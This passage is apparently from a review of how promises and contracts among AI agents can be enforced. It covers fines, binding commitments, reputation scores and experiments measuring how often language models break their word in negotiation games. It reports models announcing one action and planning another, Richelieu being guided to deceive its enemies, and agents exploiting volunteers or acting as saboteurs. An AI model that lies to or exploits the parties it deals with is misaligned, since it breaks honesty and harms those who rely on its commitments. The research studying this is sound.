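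Each agent has a separate policy for each of the three stages, and Zhu and colleagues train these policies together with a method called differentiable commitment learning. Unlike a naive learner, an agent trained this way calculates how a small change in its proposal would change how likely the others are to commit, and how that would affect its own reward. If Red is slightly more likely to propose cooperation, Green is more likely to commit, which raises Red's reward, so training makes Red more likely to propose it. Red can use Green's actual policy for this calculation or an estimate of it.

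Agents could still fail to discover good plans, so one version of the method adds a penalty for proposals that leave anyone worse off than having no deal:

**λ × [sum over all agents of min(0, value of the proposal − value of no deal)]**

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, no deal is worth −2 to each player. A plan in which Red defects and Green cooperates gives Green −3, so it contributes −1 × λ. Mutual cooperation leaves both better off and contributes nothing. Although the agents remain free to reject any plan, this term does give them a reason to care about their partners when they propose one, which pure self-interest would not.

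Zhu and colleagues compared their method with independent learning, with MOCA, and with an unconstrained mediator trained to recommend actions that raise everyone's total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, their agents reached mutual cooperation, for a total reward of −2. The mediator came second. Independent learners and MOCA agents settled on mutual defection, for a total of −4.

MOCA's failure seems to contradict the earlier results in the same game. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to running MOCA without a specially chosen contract space or hand-written rules. The comparison suggests that much of MOCA's success depends on its designers choosing what the contract is about. Zhu and colleagues' own method has a simpler task, because a proposal in the prisoner's dilemma can only be "cooperate" or "defect".

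Two further tests used games of 16 steps. In one, agents move along a line, and each move forward raises an agent's own reward by 1 per round but lowers its partner's by 2. Only the agents with learned commitments cooperated. In the other, if exactly one agent gives way, it loses 1 and its partner gains 2. Otherwise both get nothing, so no agreement about a single round can benefit both. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns, earning each 1 point every two rounds.

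The method also worked in a public goods game with up to ten players, where agents agreed to more than 99% of joint plans. This rate is good evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that the method would succeed in larger groups in general, because a single refusal cancels the plan for everyone.

### What each design requires of the enforcer

| | What signing changes | Can an agent still defect? | What the enforcer needs |
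|---|---|---|---|
| Formal contracts | The rewards for each action | Yes, if it pays | To observe actions and move reward |
| Hughes and colleagues' binding contracts | The actions open to the two signatories | No | To control both agents' actions |
| Zhu and colleagues' commitments | The actions open to everyone, if all commit | No | To control all agents' actions |

Researchers disagree about whether the power to impose transfers or the power to mandate actions is easier to obtain. Zhu and colleagues object that transfers alter agents' incentives directly, which may not be feasible in practice. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) argue that mandated actions can be harder to specify or enforce than transfers. For software agents that trade, transfers look more practical, because a payment system can hold a deposit from each party but rarely controls everything a competitor's program does.

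Willis and colleagues study an even simpler contract, in which each agent commits in advance to give the others a share of its rewards. They ask how much agents can keep for themselves while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating costs an agent 1 and benefits its partner by 2. If each agent keeps a share k of its own payoff and receives 1 − k of its partner's, cooperation pays when

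**k ≤ 2 × (1 − k)**

so each can keep up to two-thirds. An enforcer of this contract doesn't have to detect defection at all, only to measure the agents' rewards and divide them. But an agent may then gain by hiding its earnings, and Willis and colleagues leave open how to make the agents carry out the transfers.

### Where dishonesty remains possible

Christoffersen and colleagues point out that their framework has no concept of breaking a contract, so signatories' compliance doesn't show that automatic fines make them honest. If a contract sets a fine of 0.5 for defecting, an agent that signs, defects and pays has done everything the contract requires. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents would comply in this way rather than cooperate, because defecting still gains them 0.5 after the fine. Compliance under masking doesn't show honesty either, because agents have no alternative, as was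 the case for the Baseline Negotiators in Diplomacy.

Enforcement does little to change the disposition of Zhu and colleagues' agents. Once trained, they almost always propose and commit to cooperation, but if the joint commitment fails, their probability of cooperating falls to zero. They reject plans in which they cooperate while their partner defects, which protects them against malicious partners. They also accept plans in which the roles are reversed, so they would take advantage of a partner that offered one.

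Fines also work less well when the enforcer makes mistakes. Suppose it detects a defection with probability q and wrongly fines a cooperator with probability e. With a fine of 1.5, defecting raises an agent's expected fine by 1.5 × (q − e), so cooperation pays only if

**1 ≤ 1.5 × (q − e)**

Without false alarms, the enforcer has to catch at least two-thirds of defections. If it wrongly fines one cooperator in ten, it has to catch about 77%. A larger fine could lower the required rate, but honest agents would then lose more when wrongly fined and might prefer not to sign. None of the results above test the effect of missed defections or wrongful fines, because the environment in a simulation records every action perfectly.

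A gap in the wording can do more damage than a weak fine. Suppose Green finds a second way to defect that has the same effect as ordinary defection but carries no fine because the contract doesn't mention it. Green signs, uses it and gets 0, while Red cooperates and gets −3. Even if Red realizes what is happening, ordinary defection would give it −2 minus the fine, or −3.5, so it goes on cooperating. Without the contract, Red would have defected and received −2. The contract leaves Red worse off because the fine deters only Red from defecting. Contracts in ordinary language are likely to contain many more such gaps than a rule written for a game with two actions.

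Agents can also lie about facts before they sign. The proposer in the theorem knows what every other agent would earn without a deal, and offers each of them barely more than that. If Green would really get −2 without a contract but persuaded Red that the figure was −1.5, Red would ask for a fixed payment of only about 0.5 instead of 1. Green would gain 0.5 from the lie and would not be fined, because the contract covers only what the agents do after signing.

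## What language models do with promises that nothing enforces

A language model that negotiates in ordinary English can promise almost anything, and often no program checks whether it keeps the promise or fines it for a breach. The rate at which models keep unenforced promises is the baseline for judging what enforcement adds, and it varies widely from game to game. In one set of experiments described below, a model kept every promise it made in one game and broke most of its promises in another.

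### Cicero and Richelieu in Diplomacy

Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero (2022) first plans its moves, and a language model then writes messages to the other players that fit the plan. If Cicero is playing France and plans to move an army from Burgundy to Marseilles, the language model receives that plan before it writes to Italy. The message should therefore reflect Cicero's plan at the time, but Cicero can still break a promise if it later changes the plan without telling Italy.

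Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often this happens. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and told the people beforehand that a computer was taking part. Cicero won 20 of the games. The researchers trained a program to extract promised moves from the messages, then compared those moves with the orders each player submitted. A player who ordered a promised move counts as having kept the promise, even if another army blocked the move.

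A program flagged 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people as broken promises, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to one another. These rates are low partly because many messages contain no promise about a specific move. They are also rough, since only about half of the flagged messages were actually broken promises, and the program missed about three in ten of the real ones. The comparison between Cicero and people holds only if the program makes similar mistakes with both. The program also can't detect some common betrayals, such as agreeing to an alliance and then attacking the ally.

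Cicero apparently broke fewer promises than the human players did, but they suspected it of lying more often. They marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They correctly spotted only five of the 45 lies that people told one another. A reputation system based on players' suspicions would have given Cicero a worse record than the people.

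People also lied more to Cicero. By their own account, 273 of their messages to it, or about 5%, were deliberate lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues think this is because the players believed that Cicero does not hold grudges. That would fit the keep-or-break condition, since an agent that never retaliates will not punish a lie. But some people may simply feel less guilty about lying to a machine.

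Cicero's record is weak evidence that honesty is an advantage, because talking did little to help it win. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful kind of message added only about 0.2 supply centers to a player's total, and the true effect could have been zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centers.

Later Diplomacy agents keep track of other players' honesty. Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Richelieu*, describe an agent built on a general language model, such as GPT-4 or Llama 3, that learns by playing against itself. After each turn, it checks whether what each player said was true (1) or false (0), and uses the result to update that player's credibility score. When the player makes another statement, the agent considers three things:

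- whether the statement fits what the agent believes the player is trying to achieve, which matters most
- what happened in similar situations in its memory
- the player's credibility score

The score helps Richelieu protect itself, much as DipBlue's trust scores did, but doesn't make its own promises more reliable. Before replying, Richelieu also considers whether it needs to deceive the other player, and its designers guide it to try to deceive its enemies. The score can still deter other players from lying if they know that a low score will lose them Richelieu's cooperation.

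### One-shot games with assigned promises

Diplomacy makes it hard to tell what a model would gain from a breach. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, used six much simpler games in which they could calculate the gain exactly:

- **Diner's Dilemma:** Players split a restaurant bill equally, so anyone who orders the expensive dish passes most of its cost to the others.
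- **Public Goods:** Each player has five tokens. The game multiplies the tokens that players contribute by 1.5 and divides them equally.
- **Volunteer's Dilemma:** A volunteer gets nothing and everyone else gets 1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5.
- **El Farol Bar:** Going out pays 10 if fewer than half of the players go, and costs 5 otherwise. Staying home pays nothing.
- **Tragedy of the Commons:** Each player catches up to five fish, but if the total exceeds three per player, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything.
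- **Weakest Link:** The lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, and effort is costly.

Each game lasted one round, with three to five players. The model was told what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, and then chose its action. The researchers wrote all the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. The models therefore did not choose the promises that they kept or broke.

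They sorted each breach by its effect on the model and on the group, assuming that everyone else did what they had announced:

| Type of breach | The model's payoff | The group's welfare | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Stays the same or rises | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Stays the same or falls | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Stays the same or falls | Stays the same or falls | 19.3% |

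Suppose three players share the lake, which collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has announced that it will catch two, and each of the others has announced four. If everyone keeps their word, they catch ten, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. If the model catches one instead, the lake survives and all three keep their catch, so the breach is win-win. An institution that fined every breach would discourage this choice too.

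The win-win category also includes less generous behavior. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, Shi and colleagues count the group's welfare as unchanged as long as at least one person volunteers. If two players have promised to volunteer and only one backs out, that player gains 1 and its breach counts as win-win. If both back out to gain 1, everyone loses 5.

On average, the nine models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases:

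| Model | All games | Public Goods, five players | Breaches where its reasoning ignored the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 83% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 48% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 83% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 51% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 21% | 47% |
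| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 0% | 59% |

Suppose an agent makes every announcement equally often and ignores its announcement when choosing an action. It will break its word half the time in the three games with two actions and five-sixths of the time in the three games with six, for an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini's rates match these almost perfectly, in each game as well as overall. Its announcements apparently had no effect on its actions, so it probably wasn't choosing to betray anyone.

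In Public Goods, a player always earns most by contributing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke their word 83% of the time in this game, as we would expect if they broke every promise to contribute. Qwen3-30B kept all of its promises. But it also stuck to its announcements in the Weakest Link when changing its effort would have helped it without hurting the group, so its low overall rate of breaking promises is partly due to failing to notice better options.

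The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches. About half of the explanations did not mention the announcement. About one in six used explicit words such as "lie" or "betray", or reasoned strategically about the promise. The rest mentioned the announcement neutrally or acknowledged a change of mind. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models break promises without saying so, and that this looks more like careless pursuit of a payoff than deliberate deception. However, by their own scores, only three of the nine models ignored the announcement in most of their explanations. A model can also register a breach without mentioning it in its explanation.

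The instructions also matter, because they told each model to maximize its payoff and didn't mention keeping promises. The experiment therefore shows that an assigned promise usually doesn't stop a model from following its instructions, but leaves open how a model would treat a promise it had made itself.

### Promises repeated over ten rounds

Largely the same team went on to study promises that the models made themselves. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, used the same six games, but had groups of five agents play each one for ten rounds. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Each round had four steps:

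1. Each agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it would announce.
2. The agents made their announcements one after another, so later speakers could see what earlier ones had promised.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and chose its action.
4. Everyone saw what the others had announced, done and earned. Each agent then gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5, with a short assessment, which it saw again when planning the next round.

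Any breach was therefore certain to be detected, and the agents could recognize the offender in later rounds. But the rules set no fine for a breach, and in most of these games an agent can't punish one offender without hurting everyone else. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, an agent that orders the expensive dish in revenge adds to the whole table's bill.

Future rounds could in principle have made cooperation worthwhile. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each earns 3. If one switches to the expensive dish, it earns 6.8 and the others earn 1.8. If everyone orders the expensive dish from then on, each earns 2. A breach therefore gains 3.8 now and loses 1 in each later round, so the keep-or-break condition is

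**3.8 ≤ 1 × d/(1 − d)**

An agent has to expect nearly four more rounds on average. The instructions for the first round described the choice as private and didn't mention that nine more rounds would follow, or that the other agents would find out what each agent had done. We can therefore learn little from behavior in that round about how the models respond to being found out.

Across all six games, groups of Claude agents broke 33% of their promises on average, GPT-5.2 agents 48% and Llama agents 64%. These averages hide large differences between games. Claude's rate ranged from 0% in the Weakest Link to 62% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's from 15% to 97%, and Llama's from 10% to 99%. The results for two of the games show how differently the models changed over ten rounds:

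| Game and model | Broken promises, first round | Last round | Average payoff, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| Public Goods, Claude | 100% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| Public Goods, Llama | 89% | 90% | 5.99 | 5.21 |
| Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 90% | 92% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Diner's Dilemma, Claude | 100% | 21% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Diner's Dilemma, Llama | 96% | 98% | 2.96 | 3.00 |

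GPT-5.2 agents seem to have learned to keep their word in Public Goods, but by the last round they had stopped promising to contribute and were honestly announcing that they would give almost nothing. Their contributions in that round can be worked out from their payoffs, because a group's average payoff in this game is 5 plus half of the average contribution. They gave an average of only 0.06 tokens out of 5.

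Claude agents became more honest and more cooperative. In the first round, every Claude agent broke its promise and contributed nothing. By the last round, they contributed about 2.1 tokens on average and kept 92% of their promises. Llama agents continued to break their promises, and their average contribution fell from about 2 tokens to 0.4.

GPT-5.2 did not become more honest in the Diner's Dilemma. Its agents ordered the expensive dish in every round, yet in at least 90% of cases they first promised to order the cheap one. These promises can't have fooled anyone for long, because the agents gave one another trust scores close to 1, meaning that they expected the others to lie or defect. Once nobody believes promises, an agent gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. GPT-5.2 therefore had no incentive to change what it said, and the payoffs can't explain why it became honest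 in one game but not in the other.

Promises were easiest to keep when keeping them did not conflict with self-interest. In the Weakest Link game, an agent that expects everyone else to make the full effort earns most by doing the same, so a promise to make the full effort is what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing. Claude agents promised and made the full effort in all 1,000 of their choices. GPT-5.2 agents broke 57% of their promises in the first round and 11% in the last, while Llama agents went from 72% to 10%.

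Repetition sometimes led to more broken promises. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises rose from 10% to 33%, as its agents increasingly left it to others to volunteer. Shi and colleagues think the model learned to take advantage of volunteers. None of the games shows a clear jump in broken promises in the last round, but the models were never told which round would be last, so this isn't evidence that they would keep their promises in a round they knew was final.

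### When breaking a promise helps the others

A high rate of broken promises does not always mean that agents are exploiting one another. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98% of their promises and earned an average of 2.99, close to the highest average the group could reach. They announced that they would order the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one, and each breach saved the other four agents 1.2 apiece. GPT-5.2 agents broke almost as many promises, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and earned only 2.

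A fine large enough to make every agent keep its word could have made the Llama group worse off. If the agents had kept announcing the expensive dish, they would have had to order it, and each would have earned 2 instead of 3. They could have avoided this by announcing the cheap dish, but the results don't show that they would have learned to. The contracts described earlier avoid the problem by fining defection, whatever an agent has said beforehand.

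Their trust scores were also a poor guide to how they behaved. The Llama agents gave one another an average of 1.07, close to the lowest possible score, although nearly all of them were cooperating in every round. The scores reflected the agents' unreliable announcements rather than their cooperation.

The opposite can happen when each agent expects another to keep its promise. In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98% of their promises and each lost 5. Nobody volunteered, so almost all of them must have promised to volunteer and then backed out. Under the classification in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, each breach would count as win-win, because it does no harm if at least one of the other agents keeps its word.

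### Breaches that agents plan in advance

Because the agents wrote private plans, Shi and colleagues could compare what an agent planned, announced and did. This separates sincerity from keeping one's word, as the three suppliers at the start of the discussion did. Averaged over the six games, with every agent in a group running the same model, the results were:

| What the agent did | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Llama |
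|---|---|---|---|
| Announced its plan and kept its word | 45% | 61% | 35% |
| Announced something else, but then did it | 6% | 6% | 1% |
| Announced its plan, then broke its word | 17% | 9% | 4% |
| Announced something else, then broke its word | 32% | 24% | 60% |

The last row contains the planned breaches, which make up about four-fifths of all breaches. Almost every breach by GPT-5.2 was planned in the Diner's Dilemma, but fewer than one in twenty were in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In that game, GPT-5.2 agents usually announced their real plans, then changed their minds after hearing the others' announcements.

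An agent that plans a breach can consider the possible fine before promising, and may decide not to promise. If an agent instead changes its mind after promising, the fine has to outweigh whatever it has just learned. Letting agents revise their announcements after hearing the others might prevent some of these breaches without any fine.

There are two reasons to be careful with the figures. A model's written plan may not reflect what determines its behavior, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Each agent also had to state separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ, and it was reminded of its plan before it acted. Agents that never had to write a plan might plan fewer breaches.

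All the agents in these games could do whatever they promised. Outside a game, a language model may promise something it can't do, such as checking on a delivery tomorrow when it will no longer be running. If it fails to check, a partner can't tell from the result whether the model lied, changed its mind or never had the ability.

A fine can't give the model an ability that it lacks, but it can make promises more cautious. Suppose that making a promise earns an agent 2, the agent pays a fine of 5 if it fails to deliver, and keeping the promise costs nothing. If p is the chance that it will be able to deliver, the promise is worthwhile only if

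**5 × (1 − p) ≤ 2**

so p must be at least 60%. An agent that can estimate p will stop making promises it is unlikely to be able to keep. One that overestimates its abilities will go on making them and paying the fines. A penalty meant only for liars would treat such an agent as dishonest, when the remedy is to tell it what it can do or to check its abilities before accepting the promise.

### Groups that mix different models

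An agent's honesty and earnings also depend on which models it plays with. Shi and colleagues put one or two agents running one model in a group where the rest ran another. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four others did badly:

| Group | Llama's payoff | The others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, speaking first, and four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, speaking last, and four GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 2.68 |
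| One Llama, speaking first, and four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Llama, speaking last, and four Claude | −0.10 | 2.67 |

Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so an agent that orders the expensive dish earns exactly 5 more than one that orders the cheap dish in the same round. We can therefore work out from the payoffs how often Llama cooperated by ordering the cheap dish. When it spoke first among GPT-5.2 agents, it did so in about 31% of rounds, while the GPT-5.2 agents almost never did. Among Claude agents, it did so in about 52%. Llama cooperated much less than with other Llama agents, but still enough to lose heavily.

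Shi and colleagues think these losses occur because Llama treats the other models' promises as commitments and adjusts to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat promises as cheap talk. Llama did worse when it spoke last and so heard more promises, which fits this explanation. But their measure of whether agents follow one another's announcements doesn't clearly support it. Claude's actions matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time when Llama spoke first, while Llama's actions matched Claude's announcements only 55% of the time. An action can match an announcement by coincidence, so the measure doesn't show who was following whom.

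The results for groups with two Llama agents are also puzzling. The Llamas again earned less than the others when they played with three Claude agents, but they are listed as earning 2.85 more than the others when they played with three GPT-5.2 agents. For that to be true, the GPT-5.2 agents must have ordered the cheap dish in about nine of ten rounds, although they ordered the expensive one in every round when they played among themselves. Either the second Llama changed their behavior that much or the results contain an error. The evidence that other models exploit Llama is therefore stronger for a lone Llama than for Llama in general.

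One agent can earn much more than another without harming it. The largest difference in payoffs was in El Farol Bar, where a single Claude agent earned up to 8.51 more per round than four Llama agents. When Llama agents play this game among themselves, they announce that they will go to the bar, then nearly always stay home and earn nothing. The Claude agent could usually have the bar to itself without taking anything from the Llama agents.

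A model's partners can also affect how honest it is without changing how it acts. One GPT-5.2 agent playing the Diner's Dilemma with four Claude agents was deceptive in only 21% of rounds when it spoke first, compared with 97% in a group of GPT-5.2 agents. It still ordered the expensive dish almost every time, as did the Claude agents, but they had all learned to say so openly. Shi and colleagues report that trust scores between the two models rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 while every agent continued to earn 2. An agent that chose its partners by these scores would have preferred this mixed group to the group of Llama agents, who trusted one another least but earned 3.

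## Reputation carried from one negotiation to the next

Many agents will deal with a given partner only once, so a partner they cheat cannot retaliate in a later deal. Reputation can still deter them from cheating, but only if their later partners, who did not see the breach, receive a record of it, believe the record and act on it.

The keep-or-break condition shows how reliable these steps need to be. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Play continues after each round with probability 0.8, so an agent expects four more rounds. Let s be the chance that a later partner receives the record, believes it and responds by defecting. Once an agent has a permanently bad record, it has no reason to behave well, so it also defects against partners who have not heard. It earns 3 from them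 and 1 from the others, or 3 − 2s on average, while an honest agent earns 2. The breach gains 1 now and loses 2s − 1 in each later round, so honesty pays only if

**1 ≤ (2s − 1) × 4**

which means that s must be at least 0.625. If the three steps are independent and equally reliable, each has to work about 86% of the time. Direct retaliation is simpler because the punisher is the victim, who already knows what happened.

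### How strangers can enforce an agreement

Agents that keep changing partners can sometimes deter cheating without any records. Suppose eight agents pair off at random each round, and any agent that suffers a defection defects against everyone from then on. If Red cheats Green, both defect in the next round and may create two more defectors. A round later all eight may be defecting, which leaves Red with nobody to cheat. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that fear of this chain reaction can keep self-interested strangers cooperating. However, one mistake can end cooperation for the whole group.

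Records let agents single out an offender for punishment, but they can also make punishers look like offenders. If Blue defects against Red to punish it for an earlier offense, Blue's record will show a defection. A later partner who sees the defection but not the reason for it may punish Blue, and an agent that expects this will prefer to leave Red unpunished.

An old rule called Standing solves the problem by making an agent's label depend on whom it defects against. Every agent starts with the label "good" and becomes "bad" if it defects against a good partner. Defecting against a bad partner leaves its label unchanged. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Blue therefore keeps its good label when it punishes Red, and in a prisoner's dilemma it also earns more in that round by defecting than by cooperating.

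Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *CoopEval* that this rule can sustain cooperation with credible punishments if agents are likely enough to play again. The proof requires a full record of what each partner did, to whom, and what those agents had done before. If agents see only their partner's own past games, the paper proves a weaker result, in which agents might have no reason to carry out the punishments they threaten.

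### What a new name is worth

A bad record does not deter an agent that can take a new name. If new names are free and everyone treats newcomers as well as established partners, an offender loses nothing by starting again. The others can prevent this only by treating newcomers worse.

Suppose partners defect against every newcomer for its first few rounds, so that it earns 1 a round instead of 2. With one such round, an offender that changes its name expects to lose 0.8, which is less than the 1 it gained from the breach. With two rounds, it expects to lose 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, which is more than it gained. But honest newcomers also earn less in those two rounds, and so do the partners who could have cooperated with them. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick named their 2001 paper, "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", after this loss.

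An entry fee of 1.25 for a new name would deter the same offender, which has an 80% chance of needing one. Somebody can still use the money from the fee, whereas the value of lost cooperation is gone. Another option is to attach the record to something hard to replace, such as the company that runs the agent. This matters for software because an operator can start another copy of an agent under a new name at almost no cost.

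### Turning conduct into a score

A long record is easier to use as a single number. In 2002 Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed the beta reputation system, which turns counts of good and bad conduct into a score between 0 and 1. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, adapted it for language models that negotiate repeatedly. After each game, an agent reports p positive and n negative observations about each counterpart, and a program updates two running totals:

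**new positive total = 0.9 × old positive total + p/(p + n)**

**new negative total = 0.9 × old negative total + n/(p + n)**

**score = (positive total + 1)/(positive total + negative total + 2)**

If an agent has nothing to report, the program adds zero to both totals. The factor 0.9 gradually reduces the weight of older results, and dividing by p + n stops a game from counting more because the agent made more observations in it. The score is the mean of a beta distribution, a standard way to estimate a probability from counts of successes and failures.

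Suppose Green has never dealt with Red. Both totals are 0, so Red's score is 1/2. In their first game, Red keeps three commitments and breaks one. The positive total becomes 0.75 and the negative total becomes 0.25, so the score is 1.75/3, or about 0.58. In the second game, Red breaks both of its commitments. The positive total falls to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, the negative total rises to 0.9 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.225, and the score drops to 1.675/3.9, or about 0.43.

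Because of the forgetting, the two totals together can never reach 10, so the score always stays between 1/12 and 11/12.

### Language models with changing partners

Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation directly with repeated play against the same partner. They used four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma described above
- a three-player public goods game
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns
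- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and the lower one takes business from the higher

The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was told to maximize its own points. The agents made no promises, so the results measure cooperation rather than whether agents keep their word.

In the repetition condition, the same players met in every round. In the two reputation conditions, players changed partners at random. One showed an agent what its partner had done in the last three rounds. The other also showed what the partner's earlier opponents had done before meeting it, and so on back. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates:

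| Game | Single round | Same partner | Changing partners, partner's record | Changing partners, extended record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 2% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 43% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% |

Reputation helped in three of the games but had no effect in the traveler's dilemma. In separate tests, the models wrote and voted on payment contracts, and these contracts brought the average to 80%.

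The incentives to cooperate were strong enough. A defection in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 and disappears from the record after three rounds, but if every partner punishes it until then, the offender expects to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95. The models did not punish defections in this way, so the threat was not real.

In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except the two Geminis chose the selfish action 50% to 100% of the time. Those defections went into their records, and models defected in 80% to 100% of cases against a partner that had defected in the previous round. If agents punish every recorded defection, including defections that were themselves punishments, defection can spread much as it does in Kandori's chain reaction. A pair that keeps playing together can cooperate regardless of what happens in other pairs. Tewolde and colleagues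 suggest that when partners change, a few uncooperative agents may be enough to undermine cooperation for everyone.

Surprisingly, models also cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. Agents had no history only in the first round, so the models may simply have become less cooperative as the game went on. But if models do favor strangers over agents that have cooperated, an agent would do better to take a new name than to build a good record.

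The models' explanations suggest the same weakness. Under reputation, 58% of explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions, and none gave reciprocity as a reason for acting. The models occasionally gave that reason when partners stayed the same.

The extended record was less effective in all four games, even though it contains what an agent needs to tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the additional information, or the way they presented it, does more harm than good. Their further tests in the prisoner's dilemma, which varied the length of the record and the chance of another round, make this less certain, because the extended record did better in two of the five settings. Cooperation tended to be higher with shorter records and a lower chance of another round, although a shorter future should make cheating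 more attractive.

The gap between repetition and reputation might also narrow if operators replaced models that earned little. In a simulation where better-scoring models gradually took over, the figure for repetition rose from 59% to 99%. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation, because each agent's payoff with reputation depends on the whole population, which keeps changing.

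### Gossip and the right to walk away

RepuNet is a reputation system in which agents can refuse to deal with one another. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested it in three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary resource-sharing game and an investment game. Agents kept cooperating in all three with RepuNet, whereas without it exploitation spread until cooperation collapsed.

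After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It also writes an assessment of itself, based on how it thinks others see it. If the encounter left it satisfied or dissatisfied enough, it may tell a third agent, who then updates its own assessment. The agent then decides whether to keep its link to the partner. These links determine whom an agent is likely to meet, so an agent that loses links also loses chances to trade.

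| | CoopEval | RepuNet |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of partner | Random, with no right to refuse | Depends on links that agents can cut |
| What an agent knows about others | Their recent actions | A written assessment and a score |
| Source of the information | The environment, always accurate | The agent's own dealings and gossip |
| How to punish | Defect | Defect or cut the link |

RepuNet lets agents cut links with suspected cheats, which probably explains much of the difference in results. In CoopEval, an agent can protect itself from a suspected cheat only by defecting, which damages its own record. Ren and colleagues found that cooperative agents in RepuNet formed tight clusters and left exploitative agents isolated, which keeps a few defectors from disrupting everyone's dealings.

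RepuNet also repeatedly prompts agents to think about reputations, including their own, which might encourage cooperation even if no agent acted on the scores. Ren and colleagues found that removing any single component reduced cooperation and could make it collapse completely, so cutting links alone is not enough. The two studies also used different games and instructions, and no experiment has added RepuNet's links to CoopEval without changing anything else.

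Unlike people, the agents preferred to share praise rather than complaints. Gossip is therefore a weak deterrent, since news of a breach may never reach the offender's next partner. An agent that cuts its own links after being cheated doesn't depend on such news.

### Agents that identify a saboteur and still fail to agree

Sarker and colleagues tested what happens when agents have a good record of their counterparts but have to decide for themselves how to use it. Five parties negotiate 20 projects in sequence. For each project, they have to settle five issues with four options apiece, which makes 1,024 possible deals. The parties take turns proposing deals for up to 15 rounds, and a deal passes if at least four of the five accept it.

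One party is a saboteur whose secret goal is for every negotiation to fail. The other four could outvote it, and every game has at least seven deals that would satisfy all four. However, one or two of the four are hard bargainers, which hold out for more than the minimum they need. Agents do not see transcripts of earlier games, so they carry forward only a private trust score for each counterpart.

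The agents formed their scores by the beta rule, by a fixed list of five behavioral measures (such as how often a party's rejection blocked a deal), or by their own criteria. In the games with two hard bargainers, the honest agents ranked the saboteur last in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments by the fifth game. Over all 20 games, the beta rule ranked the saboteur last in about 90% to 95% of assessments. Each of the other two methods did better than the beta rule with one model and worse with the other.

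The scores did little for the outcome unless the agents also received instructions on how to use them. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in agreement under the beta rule, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast:

| Model and group | No scores | Scores only | Scores with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 45.0 | 46.0 |
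| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 35.5 | 68.5 |

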